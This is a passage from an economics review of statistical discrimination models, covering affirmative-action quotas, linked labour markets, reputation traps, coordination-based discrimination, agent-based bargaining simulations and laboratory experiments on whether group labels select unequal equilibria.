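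Pareto-efficient selection does not settle the choice between the patronising equilibrium and the one with both groups at 60%. B workers do better when employers patronise them, because they get the better job just as often and spend less on qualifying. Employers do worse, because they lose 0.2 on each B worker instead of gaining 0.4. An analyst who wants a single prediction could choose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. For each B worker, the worker and the employer together get 0.78 when both groups are at 60% and 0.28 in the patronising equilibrium, so this rule selects the equilibrium with both groups at 60%.

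The measured effect of the quota then depends on what the analyst assumed about the situation before it.

| Rule before the quota | Rule after the quota | B workers qualified | B workers in the better job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | Highest total payoff | 60% to 60% | 70% to 70% |
| Label selects | Label selects | 40% to 40% | 20% to 70% |
| Label selects | Highest total payoff | 40% to 60% | 20% to 70% |

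If the analyst uses the first rule both before and after the quota, the quota has no effect, because the groups were already equal. With the second rule both times, it redistributes jobs but doesn't change skills. The analyst finds that the quota makes B workers more skilled only in the last row, where the group label determines the equilibrium before the quota and efficiency determines it afterwards. That gain comes entirely from changing the rule. A quota might change what people expect of one another, but an analyst who relies on this needs to explain how it happens.

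Coate and Loury test which equilibria are stable by letting employers learn from each cohort, as in the market without a quota. Suppose that W makes up more than eight-ninths of workers, that 60% of W remains qualified, and that employers believe 59% of B is qualified. To meet the quota, employers accept a few B workers who fail the test. This slightly weakens B workers' incentive to qualify, and about 58.5% of the next cohort does so. The share falls to 57.9% in the following cohort and keeps falling until it reaches 40%. Equality at 60% is therefore unstable, and Coate and Loury conclude that the patronising equilibrium is the only stable one. This is correct as long as W remains at 60%, but an equilibrium with both groups at 40% would also survive small errors.

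The same process has a different outcome when the groups are closer in size. If W makes up three-quarters of workers, employers accept every unclear result from B and refuse some from W. In the next cohort, 60% of B and 52.5% of W qualify, and over later cohorts both groups settle at 60%. This happens whenever W is between about 53% and 89% of the workforce.

If the groups are equal in size, the quota lowers W to B's level. An employer loses 0.25 by refusing an unclear W worker and about 0.29 by accepting an unclear B worker, so employers begin by refusing every W worker with an unclear result. Only 40% of the next W cohort qualifies, along with about 46% of the B cohort. It is then no longer worth accepting workers with unclear results from either group, and both groups settle at 40%. With the same test, costs and wages, the same quota can patronise B, raise B to W's level or lower W to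 B's, depending on how many B workers there are.

### Quotas with one rule throughout, and subsidies

Coate and Loury also study a quota in a case where group membership does not determine which equilibrium is played. They suppose that B workers find it harder to qualify, perhaps because their schools are worse, and that each group is in its own Pareto-efficient equilibrium. The law then requires employers to narrow the gap in promotions slightly. Employers lower the standard for B and raise it for W, so more B workers get the better job. If both standards were below the level at which workers gain most from qualifying, B workers now have less reason to qualify and W workers have more, so the skill gap widens. If both standards were above that level, the skill gap narrows. Since the rule for selecting an equilibrium never changes, these effects come entirely from incentives.

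A payment to B workers who get the better job avoids the link because it does not affect how employers treat W. In the three-result example, a payment of slightly more than 0.2 would make the job worth more than 1 to a B worker. More than half of B would then qualify even if employers refused unclear results, so employers would start to accept them. The government could later withdraw the payment, and 60% of B would still qualify. Coate and Loury generally prefer such payments to quotas and to subsidies for employers, both of which can lead employers to lower the standard too far.

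Coate and Loury allow an exception when employers believe that nobody in B is qualified and give none of them the better job. A reward for getting that job then has no effect, however large it is. A subsidy to employers also fails. If it is smaller than the loss on an unqualified worker, employers still refuse everyone in B, and if it is larger, they accept everyone in B, so nobody there needs to qualify. Coate and Loury think a quota may then be the only way to make progress.

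### When production needs both kinds of work

A quota links the groups by law, but they can also be linked without government intervention. Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, object that if the groups are separable, W has no reason to care whether B escapes the bad equilibrium. Laws that kept Black workers out of good jobs, as in the American South or under apartheid in South Africa, would then not have benefited white workers. In their own model, W gains from B's disadvantage.

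Anyone can do the simple task, but only workers who have invested in training can do the complex one. Output depends on the amount *C* of qualified labour in the complex task and the amount *S* of labour in the simple task, and a firm needs both to produce anything. As in Coate and Loury's model, firms see a test result, but here they compete for workers. A worker in the simple task earns what an extra worker in that task adds to output. A worker in the complex task earns what an extra qualified worker adds, multiplied by the chance that this worker is qualified.

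Now suppose that more W workers train. Qualified labour becomes less scarce, so its value falls, while the value of simple labour rises. A B worker has less to gain from the complex task and earns more in the simple one, so fewer B workers train. Moro and Norman prove that investment by one group either weakens the other's incentive to invest or leaves it unchanged. For W workers, an opposing effect strengthens the incentive. When more of them train, employers have more confidence in any W worker with a given test result, and pay that worker more in the complex task. W workers can therefore have a strong reason to train while B workers have almost none.

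Imperfect information is essential to this. If firms could see who was qualified, they would pay all qualified workers one wage and all unqualified workers another. The difference between the two wages, and so the incentive to train, would be the same for W and B.

In Moro and Norman's main numerical example, output is the square root of *C* × *S*, the groups are equal in size, and the test gives the right answer two times out of three. Training costs are spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.18, so a tenth of workers would train even if it didn't raise their pay. The model has only one equilibrium in which the groups behave alike, but it also has an unequal one in which all B workers do the simple task.

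| | Equal equilibrium, either group | Unequal equilibrium, W | Unequal equilibrium, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who train | 26.9% | 54.8% | 10% |
| Wage after a high test result | 0.380 | 0.576 | 0.307 |
| Wage after a low test result | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Average payoff after training costs | 0.320 | 0.416 | 0.309 |

In a separable market, identical groups can be unequal only if one group on its own would have several equilibria. In this model, a single group has only one equilibrium, but two groups together have more than one. As long as W workers behave as they do in the table, the only sensible response for B workers is to stay as they are. Moro and Norman prove that whenever the equal equilibrium is unique, the group that trains more in an unequal equilibrium is better off than it would be in the equal one. W workers therefore have a reason to defend the inequality.

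The two groups' outcomes are linked because production needs both kinds of work. If total output were just the sum of the two tasks' outputs, the groups' outcomes would again be separable, and the groups would agree about which equilibrium was best.

### Efficient selection can favour inequality

In the table, W prefers one equilibrium and B prefers the other, so Pareto efficiency rules out neither. Choosing by total payoff would favour the unequal equilibrium, where the average across both groups is about 0.36, compared with 0.32 in the equal one. When one group trains much more than the other, firms can use group membership to help predict who is trained, and they assign fewer people to the wrong task.

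Everyone can be better off in an unequal equilibrium than in an equal one. Moro and Norman show this by changing one assumption in the example, raising training costs to between 0.03 and 0.23. In the only equal equilibrium, nobody trains. Since firms need both kinds of labour, they produce nothing and everybody earns nothing. In an unequal equilibrium, 39% of W workers train and no B workers do, but output is positive and everyone earns a wage, about 0.25 for each B worker. This equilibrium Pareto-dominates the equal one, so an analyst who rules out Pareto-dominated equilibria will predict that two identical groups end up unequal. In Coate and Loury's model, the same criterion ruled out Arrow's kind of discrimination.

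Group size may also help to explain discriminatory laws. If W is small and all B workers do the simple task, qualified workers are so scarce that firms would profit from trying B workers in the complex task, even though few of them are qualified. B workers then have a reason to train, and the segregation breaks down. In the table's example, this happens when W is less than about 21% of workers. Yet W would gain most from keeping the complex task to itself when it is this small. Moro and Norman infer that a small ruling group would need something like apartheid legislation to preserve an inequality that a larger group could maintain without it.

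Moro and Norman (1999), in *Affirmative Action in a Competitive Economy*, add a quota to a version of this model. Because wages adjust, the quota usually gives B workers more reason to train if nobody else's behaviour changes. More B workers also train in the most unequal equilibrium with the quota than in the most unequal one without it. But unequal equilibria can still exist, and the quota can leave B workers worse off.

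B workers can lose under the quota because firms have to put some of them in the complex task even if hardly any are qualified, and competition makes firms pay each of these workers only what that worker is likely to produce. A B worker in the simple task then earns the same as the least promising B worker in the complex task, which may be very little. Moro and Norman give a case where the quota doesn't change the share of each group that trains, and every B worker is worse off. In another case, the quota leaves only an equal equilibrium, and every B worker gains. They acknowledge that they have no theory of which equilibrium will follow the policy, so they compare whole sets of equilibria. Fang and Moro also note that comparisons with and without a quota depend on how equilibria are selected.

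### Links through job search

Unequal equilibria can arise even when employers know who is skilled. Fang and Moro describe a model published in 2000 by George Mailath, Larry Samuelson and Avner Shaked, in which employers have difficulty finding workers. Each firm can employ one worker. Firms look for skilled workers, skilled workers look for vacancies, and they bargain over the wage when they meet. A firm can search in both groups or in only one.

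Suppose that firms search only among W workers. Skilled B workers can still approach firms, but they find jobs less often, so fewer of them acquire the skill. Their bargaining position is also weaker, so they accept lower wages, and a firm that meets a skilled B worker earns more than it would from a skilled W worker. Firms still do not search for B workers, because so few are skilled that the search would usually fail. This outcome can persist if firms' own searches account for a large enough share of meetings, since B workers then have little chance of finding work by themselves. The groups are linked because they compete for the same vacancies. The model has only one equilibrium in which firms ignore the label.

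In Gu and Norman's *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2020), the same fixed share of each group is qualified, and workers do not choose whether to train. Instead, qualified workers decide whether to accept a poorly paid job or wait for a better one. Firms with good jobs cannot see who is qualified, so they judge each applicant partly by the share of unemployed workers in the applicant's group who are qualified.

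If qualified women accept poorly paid jobs, for example, the average quality of the remaining unemployed women falls. Firms with good jobs then set a higher standard for women, which gives qualified women more reason to accept a poorly paid job. Men who hold out for good jobs create the opposite cycle. The groups are linked because both affect how many firms of each kind enter the market. Unequal equilibria can exist even if a single group would have only one equilibrium.

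Coate and Loury's model implies that the group with worse prospects ends up less skilled. Against this, Gu and Norman point out that women now acquire more education than men, and that some evidence suggests Black Americans have stronger incentives to acquire skills than white Americans. In Gu and Norman's model, the groups are equally skilled but still have different jobs. A quota also works better than in Coate and Loury's model, because it eliminates all the unequal equilibria. If a smaller share of unemployed women than of unemployed men are qualified, the quota forces firms to set a lower standard for women, which gives qualified women a better reason to hold out for a good job. The lower standard cannot discourage training, because nobody in the model chooses whether to train.

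### Links through ratings and attention

*Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* replaces employers with buyers on an online platform, who choose sellers by their ratings. A seller's quality changes from time to time, and the platform can correct an outdated rating only after a sale. Suppose that buyers prefer well-rated sellers from group 1 to well-rated sellers from group 2. Group 1 then makes more sales, so the platform discovers its low-quality sellers sooner and removes their good ratings. As a result, a well-rated seller is more likely to be high quality in group 1 than in group 2, which justifies the buyers' preference.

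Discrimination appears only among sellers with good ratings. If buyers give more attention to badly rated sellers in group 1, the platform finds the good ones and raises their ratings. The badly rated sellers who remain in group 1 are then less attractive, so buyers return to group 2. The number of buyers is fixed, so more attention to one group means less for the other. Gu and Norman note that this model, like theirs, can have discriminatory equilibria when only one equilibrium treats the groups equally.

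In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022), Federico Echenique and Anqi Li consider an employer who chooses between candidates from two groups and must make an effort to learn about them. The employer may concentrate on one group because its members are more likely to have invested in skills, and they invest because they expect the employer's attention. The groups compete for this attention, so inequality between them does not require each group to have several equilibria of its own. Under some conditions, the employer likes the discriminatory equilibrium best.

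### Links that leave the original problem in place

Ashley Craig and Roland Fryer (2017), in *Complementary Bias*, let both sides of the market form stereotypes. Firms try to infer whether workers have acquired skills, and workers try to infer whether firms have invested in making them productive. This links the beliefs of workers and firms but does not link the two groups of workers, and the groups still differ only when more than one equilibrium is possible within a group. A policy that acts on employers alone achieves less than it would in Coate and Loury's model, because workers may continue to expect firms not to invest in them.

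Lily Hu and Yiling Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, link the groups through a rule that applies only at the start of a career. Firms must hire equal proportions of both groups into temporary jobs, but can hire whomever they like for permanent ones. Workers who do well improve their group's reputation, which encourages later cohorts to invest. Eventually the government can drop the rule. The improvement can last only if the market has a second, better equilibrium where it can stay without the rule.

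A link can also remove inequality between the groups. Fang and Moro describe a 2008 model by Shubham Chaudhuri and Rajiv Sethi, in which acquiring skills is easier for people whose peers have them. If the groups live entirely apart, W can be in a good equilibrium while B is in a bad one. When they mix, acquiring skills becomes harder for W and easier for B, so their skill levels converge. Enough mixing can eliminate the multiple equilibria, leaving both groups with the same share of skilled workers.

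### Mirror-image equilibria

If two linked groups are identical in every respect, including size, then for every unequal equilibrium there is another in which the groups' outcomes are swapped, just as there is for separable groups. So something must again determine which equilibrium is played, but for the two groups jointly instead of for each group separately.

A deterministic rule that ignores labels cannot choose between equilibria that differ only in which group is favoured, so it has to choose an equal equilibrium. When the groups are separable, this does no harm, because the rule can put both in the best equilibrium available. When they are linked, it can do great harm, as in Moro and Norman's example with high training costs, where it would leave everybody with nothing.

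The equal equilibrium may also be unstable. In Gu and Norman's model, qualified workers may be exactly indifferent between accepting a poorly paid job and waiting. If the share of qualified men then rose slightly, either all the men would start to wait or all the women would start to accept, and the groups' outcomes would become very different. In the ratings model, a small shift in buyers' attention can also upset the equal equilibrium. People who ignored the label could not stay at such an equilibrium for long, but the payoffs would not determine which group ended up better off.

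When groups are linked, size is one of the fundamentals, so a label-blind rule can treat two groups differently even if they differ only in size. For example, it might always select the equilibrium that favours the majority. Inequality between a majority and a minority with the same abilities and costs would then not be evidence that anyone's expectations depended on the groups' names.

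## Dynamic theory and simulation: where the selection comes from

The costs, wages and test in the three-result example do not determine whether 60% or 40% of a group ends up qualified. Dynamic models also describe how people form and revise their beliefs, so they can explain more about how a group reached its equilibrium.

In the simplest account, which Coate and Loury used to test stability, employers expect each cohort to be like the last. If they start by believing that more than half of B is qualified, 60% of the group ends up qualified. If they start with a belief below half, 40% does.

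Under this rule, each group's history determines which equilibrium it reaches. Employers apply the same rule to W and B but keep a separate record for each group, so a past difference between them can outlast its cause. Suppose a law once kept most of B out of school. After its repeal, the two groups have the same costs and opportunities, but employers still start from a low belief about B, and B workers respond to it.

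This account takes the original difference as given and makes the bad equilibrium look easy to escape. If employers and a single cohort of B workers came to expect the good equilibrium, B would move from 40% to 60% at once.

### Reputations that change slowly

Kim and Loury (2018), in *Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination*, argue that static models are misleading because they make a bad equilibrium look as if it could end whenever expectations change. In their version of Coate and Loury's model, workers retire gradually and new ones replace them. Each new worker decides once, on entering the market, whether to train. Employers cannot tell new workers from old ones and keep no record of individuals, so they judge everyone by the group's reputation, which is the share of all its workers who are qualified. Even if many more new workers train, the reputation rises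 only as fast as older workers leave.

The three-result example fits this model with a small change to the costs. Suppose that 40% of each group always trains, 40% never does, and the remaining 20% can train at a cost of 0.45. The two equilibria are still at 40% and 60%, and employers still accept unclear results once they believe that half of the group is qualified. Let a share λ of workers retire each year, and let workers discount future income at a rate δ. A new worker who expects employers to start accepting unclear results in *T* years has a lifetime gain from training of

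0.4 + 0.2*e*^(−(δ + λ)*T*).

This is 0.6 if employers change immediately and close to 0.4 if they change in the distant future. If everyone in the middle 20% trains from now on, a group whose reputation is π today reaches 50% after

*T* = (1/λ) × ln[(0.6 − π)/0.1] years.

Recovery is possible only if this *T* is short enough to make the gain at least 0.45. Suppose that 2.5% of workers retire each year and that δ is 5%. The middle 20% will then train if they expect employers to change within about 18 years. From a reputation of 40%, reaching the 50% threshold takes about 28 years. A new B worker would therefore lose by training, even if certain that everyone else would train and that employers would eventually respond. Kim and Loury call this a reputation trap. From 45%, reaching the threshold takes 16 years, so workers who expected employers to change would gain by training.

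Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling but, by the same calculation, only when a group is between 50% and about 51%. New workers who expect employers to turn against the group soon will not train, and its reputation then falls as they expected.

| Group's reputation today | What determines the outcome | Where the group ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 44% | history | 40% |
| Between 44% and 51% | expectations | 40% or 60% |
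| Above 51% | history | 60% |

Kim and Loury take this division between history and expectations from Paul Krugman, who in 1991 called the middle range the overlap. Their main theorem gives the condition under which a group in the bad equilibrium is below the overlap and so cannot recover by changing its expectations. This condition can fail. If workers in the example discounted the future at 1% a year, and the better job were still worth 0.8 over a career, they would be willing to wait almost 40 years. A group at 40% could then recover through optimism alone. Whether a change in expectations can end a bad equilibrium therefore depends on how patient workers are, how fast the workforce turns over and how costly training is.

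A training subsidy can widen the range from which a group can recover. Kim and Loury study this with costs spread evenly, as in the original three-result example. With the same retirement and discount rates, a subsidy of 0.05 or less cannot bring B to the threshold, however optimistic its members are. It only raises the qualified share from 40% to at most 45%. A subsidy between 0.05 and 0.1 works if B workers expect it to, and one above 0.1 brings B to 50% whatever they expect. Employers could match the effect of the smallest effective subsidy by accepting slightly more than a third of unclear results from B workers until the group's reputation recovered.

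These results qualify a claim in *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025), which describes statistical discrimination as a poverty trap that a group cannot escape even with the resources to invest in skills. In Kim and Loury's model, small amounts of help leave the group in the trap, but larger amounts get it out. Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, finds a related asymmetry when conditions vary at random. A group with a strong reputation can keep it after conditions worsen, while better conditions may not help a group with a poor one.

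Kim and Loury do not explain how people form expectations in the overlap. This is a harder problem than in the static model, because B workers would have to share their optimism with cohorts who have not yet entered the market. They also do not explain how one group came to have the worse reputation, beyond suggesting a past failure of coordination or a dramatic historical event.

### What employers remember

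History can select an equilibrium only if people's beliefs continue to reflect that history. Blume compares two ways employers might learn about a single disadvantaged group. The number of workers is finite, so chance makes some cohorts unusually skilled or unskilled.

Under the first rule, employers expect the next cohort to be like the last one, so an unusual cohort can change employers' expectations and move the market from one equilibrium to the other. Moves in both directions eventually happen, so the starting point stops mattering. As the market grows, it spends almost all of its time near whichever equilibrium is harder to leave by chance. If W and B had separate markets with the same fundamentals, this would be the same equilibrium for both, so group labels don't affect which equilibrium the rule selects in the long run.

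However, the long run may be too far away to matter. Suppose 10% of workers cannot learn the skill, everyone else has trained, and employers hire 100 workers from each cohort. Employers lose confidence only if more than half of a cohort is unskilled, and the chance of this is less than one in 10 billion trillion per cohort.

In the second case, employers use Bayes' rule and give all past cohorts equal weight. They also assume, wrongly, that the true share of skilled workers never changes. The market then settles permanently in one equilibrium, and a large market almost certainly stays in the one where it began. Two identical groups that started in different equilibria would therefore remain in them. Blume concludes that the past continues to affect the market if people continue to remember it. He leaves open what happens when employers remember the distant past but give it less weight.

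Blume's published abstract adds that a policy can change which equilibrium learning selects even when it does not change the set of equilibria. The draft gives a surprising example involving employers who hire from the group whatever they believe about it. Suppose that other employers hire only if they believe at least 70% of the group's workers are skilled, and that 10% of workers are skilled without training and 10% can never learn. Under the first kind of learning, the market spends nearly all its time in the good equilibrium if fewer than about 22% of employers always hire, but in the bad one if more do. A lucky cohort can easily make the group look highly skilled when there are few recruits, while a larger number gives employers a more accurate sample of a group in which hardly anyone has trained. The effect reverses only when there are so many employers who always hire that they alone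 make training worthwhile.

Employers may also learn only about the people they hire. Lepage (2020), in *Endogenous Learning and the Persistence of Employer Biases in the Labor Market*, shows that this can give rational employers lasting negative biases. They hire from a group only if their opinion of it is above a cutoff, so an employer who has a few bad experiences can stop hiring from the group and never learn that this opinion was wrong.

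The kind of job also affects whether a tiny initial difference between workers can lead to very different careers. Onuchic describes a model by Arjada Bardhi, Yingni Guo and Bruno Strulovici in which a firm slightly prefers one of two almost equal workers and tries that worker first. In research, a success reveals a good worker. If none arrives, the firm soon gives the second worker a turn, so the two have similar prospects. For an airline pilot, a failure reveals a bad worker. As long as nothing goes wrong, the firm becomes more confident in its first choice and may never try the other worker.

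Individual records can weaken the effect of a group's reputation. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) models an online platform on which passengers rate drivers. Passengers who begin with too low an opinion of minority drivers correct it as each driver collects reviews. The bias lasts only if passengers also misread the reviews. For that case, the paper assumes that they persistently judge a minority driver's quality to be 1.47 grades lower than it is, which also makes a good record less valuable to the driver. In Kim and Loury's model of the reputation trap, by contrast, employers have no memory of individual workers.

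### Employers who need to choose the same workers

In the models so far, a group's disadvantage depends on its members' decisions about training, but Kaushik Basu's model in *Discrimination as Focal Point* does not require them. Workers are equally able, but each does one task better if someone else has also hired them for another. Basu's example is a labourer who looks after one person's lawn and borrows money from another. The loan pays for seed and fertilizer, which improve the lawn, and the income from the lawn makes repayment more likely. The lawn owner and the lender therefore both do better if they choose the same labourer. Economists call such tasks strategic complements.

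An employer gets *y* if the other has chosen the same labourer and *x*, which is smaller, if not. Employers cannot agree on an individual, but they can choose at random from everybody or from one race. If both choose from a group of *w* people, they pick the same person with probability 1/*w*, so each expects

*x* + (*y* − *x*)/*w*.

With two white and two Black labourers, *y* equal to 2 and *x* equal to 1, an employer's expected payoffs are as follows.

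| This employer | Other ignores race | Other chooses a white labourer | Other chooses a Black labourer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores race | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Chooses a white labourer | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Chooses a Black labourer | 1.25 | 1 | 1.5 |

There are three equilibria, in which both employers ignore race, both favour white labourers or both favour Black labourers. The colour-blind equilibrium is fragile. While the other employer ignores race, an employer loses nothing by favouring white labourers, and can expect to earn more by doing so if there is any chance that the other has begun to favour them. Once both favour white labourers, an employer who goes back to ignoring race earns 1.25 instead of 1.5.

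Basu concludes that free competition does not remove this kind of discrimination and may even nurture it. In Basu's model unprejudiced employers earn less, whereas Arrow expected competition to favour them. Selection for efficiency would not remove the discrimination either, since employers do better and total output is higher under it. Basu accepts that affirmative action may have a cost here, but defends it on moral grounds. As an alternative, Basu suggests letting one group do the work and taxing it to support the other.

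The argument relies on employers having no better way to coordinate. If a lender could ask which labourer already had the lawn contract, it would not need to consider race, and both employers would get 2. Basu's employers do not know why some labourers are more productive, so they would not think to ask. This assumption is plausible in a large market where thousands of employers make separate decisions, but less so where references and work histories are easy to obtain. Basu attributes employers' focus on white labourers in particular to "reasons of history or whatever".

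### Fear of a boycott by one's own group

Employers may also discriminate because they fear how other members of their own group will treat them. Pȩski and Szentes (2013), in *Spontaneous Discrimination*, model a population in which people repeatedly meet in pairs, one as employer and the other as worker. Hiring is always profitable for both. Everyone has a fixed physical colour and a social colour, which carries some information about whom they have hired. An employer may acquire a black social colour by hiring either a Black worker or a white worker whose own social colour is black. Neither colour affects anyone's productivity.

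If people saw only physical colour, employers would hire everyone. Once people can also see social colour, a white employer may turn down a profitable Black worker for fear that white employers will later refuse to hire someone with a black social colour. Those employers would refuse out of the same fear. Pȩski and Szentes compare this with rules of the Indian caste system under which accepting food from a polluted person pollutes the recipient.

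Members of a group can sustain such discrimination only if an employer's average profit from hiring is less than

*K*(1 − α)μ, where *K* = *M*δγ ÷ (2*r* + δγ).

Here μ is the group's share of the population, *M* is the wage, δ is now how often people get a chance to work or hire, and *r* is the rate at which they discount the future. γ is the chance that an employer's social colour is updated after a meeting, and α is the chance that an update after hiring follows the worker's physical colour instead of their social colour. If α is 1, discrimination is impossible, because hiring a white worker with a black social colour carries no risk and nobody has reason to boycott such workers.

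Suppose people get one opportunity a year and discount at 5%, and α and γ are both one-half. A group with 80% of the population can sustain discrimination if the average profit is less than a third of the wage. For a group with 20%, the average profit has to be less than a twelfth of the wage, because its members depend less on being hired by one another.

In equilibrium, each group can shun the other, or only one group can discriminate. Statistical discrimination cannot explain the mutual case, because it assumes that a worker's colour conveys the same information to every employer. Competition again fails to remove mutual discrimination, because an employer who ignores colour earns more today but loses future work.

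Everyone does best in the colour-blind equilibrium because every meeting leads to a profitable hire, so selecting the Pareto-efficient equilibrium would mean predicting no discrimination. But in a 2011 draft, Pęski and Szentes prove that under some conditions the colour-blind equilibrium is unstable and every stable equilibrium involves discrimination. Under those conditions, efficient selection and gradual adjustment lead to opposite predictions for the same fundamentals.

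### Simulated bargaining with meaningless tags

All these models show which unequal outcomes could last. Simulations can also show such outcomes developing between groups that start out alike. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates agents who meet in random pairs to divide a sum of 100. Each demands 30, 50 or 70. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. The equilibria are an equal split and a split of 70 and 30, in which either agent can be the one who gets 70.

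Agents remember what their most recent opponents demanded and usually make the demand that would have earned the most against those demands, but sometimes choose at random. Without tags to distinguish them, agents cannot establish a convention of 70 and 30, because nobody can tell who should get the 70. In one run with 100 agents, almost everyone was demanding 50 after 80 periods. In another, some agents demanded 70 while others demanded 30, and individuals often switched between the two. This lasted for more than a billion periods and earned agents about half of what they would have earned by splitting equally.

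Axtell and colleagues then gave 50 agents a dark tag and 50 a light one. The tags had no effect on ability or payoffs, but agents now kept separate memories of dark and light opponents. Each agent remembered 20 encounters and chose at random 20% of the time. Four runs from different random starting points gave four different results.

| Periods elapsed | Among dark agents | Among light agents | Between the groups |
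|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | equal split | equal split | equal split |
| 150 | equal split | disorder | equal split |
| 225 | equal split | equal split | dark agents get 70, light agents 30 |
| 260 | equal split | disorder | dark agents dominate |

Under these payoffs, a run of chance events can become a convention. Demanding 30 always succeeds, while demanding 50 fails against anyone who demands 70. A light agent therefore does better by demanding 30 than 50 once more than 8 of its last 20 dark opponents have demanded 70. A dark agent that has seen only demands of 30 and 50 does best by demanding 70 once at least 15 of its last 20 light opponents have demanded 30. After enough of these encounters, light agents demand 30 and dark agents demand 70 because each side remembers the other doing so, and these demands reinforce those memories.

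Over the very long run, however, mathematical analysis shows that society spends nearly all its time with equal splits both within and between the groups, if memories are long, the population is much larger than the memory length and random choices are rare. But reaching that state may take a very long time. With only 10 untagged agents, memories of 13 encounters and 10% random choices, moving from disorder to equal splits took more than 100,000 periods on average. Axtell and colleagues found the change from a class system to equality so rare, even with 10 agents of each tag, that they did not try to measure how long it took. They note that change can come much faster when people deal mainly with their neighbours, because a few people can then adopt a new convention without waiting for everyone else.

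These simulations show that unequal conventions can arise by chance among identical, unprejudiced agents and can last a very long time. They do not show how likely this is, because the four tagged runs are illustrations and Axtell and colleagues do not report how often each result occurred. The game is also not a model of hiring. An equal split and a 70–30 split both use up the whole sum, so one group's loss is the other's gain, unlike in Coate and Loury's model. In *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model* (2011), Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues replicated the simulation and explored small changes to the agents' decision rules.

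### Whether group size determines who loses

In the tagged simulation the groups are the same size, and dark agents could just as easily have lost. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, shows that a difference in size can make one result more likely, because members of a minority deal with the majority far more often than the reverse. O'Connor's example in Nautilus' *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power* is an academic discipline that is 10% women. If 10 women and 90 men meet at random, about 91% of a woman's encounters are with men, but only about 10% of a man's are with women. Women therefore learn to deal with men much faster than men learn to deal with women.

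Learning quickly can be a disadvantage. Suppose people can demand 40, 50 or 60, and all three demands are equally common at first. Demanding 40 always succeeds. Demanding 50 succeeds two times in three and earns 33 on average, and demanding 60 earns an average of 20. The best demand at first is therefore 40, and the minority learns this sooner. By the time the majority has much experience of the minority, the minority is already asking for 40, so the majority learns to demand 60. Bruner calls this the cultural Red King effect, after a similar effect in evolutionary biology. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, finds the same pattern in simulations and reports that risk aversion and a preference for one's own group strengthen it.

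The effect depends on what people do at the start. If most of them began by asking for 40, the best response would be to demand 60, and the minority would learn that first and get the larger share. Feiten (2023), in *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, doubts that such models tell us much about real discrimination. Feiten finds no strong argument in the claims that the models resemble real societies, that evidence confirms them, or that they at least show how discrimination could arise.

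Group size plays a different role in other theories. In Basu's model, employers gain more by favouring a small group, because they are then more likely to choose the same person. With two white and eight Black labourers, each employer's expected payoff is 1.5 if both employers favour white labourers and about 1.13 if both favour Black labourers. In Pȩski and Szentes's model, a larger group can sustain discrimination more easily. Whether the larger or smaller group is disadvantaged therefore depends on the model. When the groups are the same size, chance or history determines which one is disadvantaged in all three theories.

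## Laboratory experiments: do people let labels choose the equilibrium?

Groups of real workers may differ in schooling, wealth or contacts, so we cannot tell from a gap between them whether their labels selected the equilibrium. In a laboratory, an experimenter can make the fundamentals equal by assigning colours at random and paying everybody by the same rules. If participants follow a deterministic rule that ignores colour, both colours should then have the same outcome. If the outcomes differ, the experimenter can check whether the gap arose spontaneously or only after one colour had a worse start.

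### Games in which somebody has to give way

In the hawk-dove game, two people contest a prize, and each either fights for it (hawk) or yields (dove). Suppose that two doves get 1 each, a hawk who meets a dove gets 2 and leaves the dove nothing, and two hawks lose 2 each. A player does best to fight a dove and yield to a hawk, so in two of the equilibria one player fights and the other yields. People who all look alike have no way to settle who should yield. In their only symmetric equilibrium, each fights a third of the time and earns two-thirds on average. If players are instead marked red or blue, they can use colour to settle who yields. Blue players might then yield whenever they meet red players, so that red gets 2 and blue gets nothing.

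In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002) randomly gave half of their players a red label and half a blue one. A discriminatory convention developed between the colours. When the same players were later given the option to cooperate, those disadvantaged by the convention cooperated with one another.

Separating people into two populations can be enough to produce an unequal equilibrium. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) had participants play a hawk-dove game continuously in 120-second periods. When everyone belonged to a single population, play came close to the symmetric equilibrium. When the experimenters matched the same people across two populations, with the same payoffs, play moved clearly towards a very unequal equilibrium. Similarly, in the simulations of Axtell and colleagues,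 one group could dominate another only when agents had tags.

A label can also affect prices. In *Discrimination*, a survey of laboratory work, Anderson, Fryer and Holt (2005) describe a market in which any price between the sellers' cost and the buyers' valuation could clear the market. The experimenters gave some participants gold stars at random, in a ceremony where the others had to applaud. Participants with stars took significantly more of the gains from trade, whether they were buyers or sellers. The ceremony may have made them bolder as well as changing what others expected of them, so the effect may not be purely one of coordination.

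Holm (2000), in *Gender Based Focal Points*, used a real social category, gender. Participants played the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. Aumann's two players settled a game like this with a coin. Holm's participants held out for their own preference significantly more often when the other player was a woman. This discrimination helped people coordinate, and average earnings were higher in mixed groups than in single-sex ones. As in Aumann's game, even the player with the smaller share can be better off with a convention than without one.

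In these games, the label settles who gets the larger share. Coate and Loury's theory requires more, because a label has to keep a group in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone, including employers. Yan Chen and Roy Chen studied equilibria of this kind in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection* (2011). Two people each choose an effort level between 110 and 170, and each earns the lower of the two levels minus three-quarters of their own. Any level they both choose is an equilibrium. Two people at 170 earn 42.5 each and two at 110 earn 27.5 each, but someone who chooses 170 while the other chooses 110 loses 17.5. These payoffs lead people with no group identity towards low effort. Chen and Chen gave some participants a strong identity by letting them chat about a puzzle with members of their own group, and these participants learned to coordinate on high effort with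 one another. The chat may have built trust as well as identity, so this is not evidence that a colour label alone would have the same effect.

### Hiring games in which the groups start out equal

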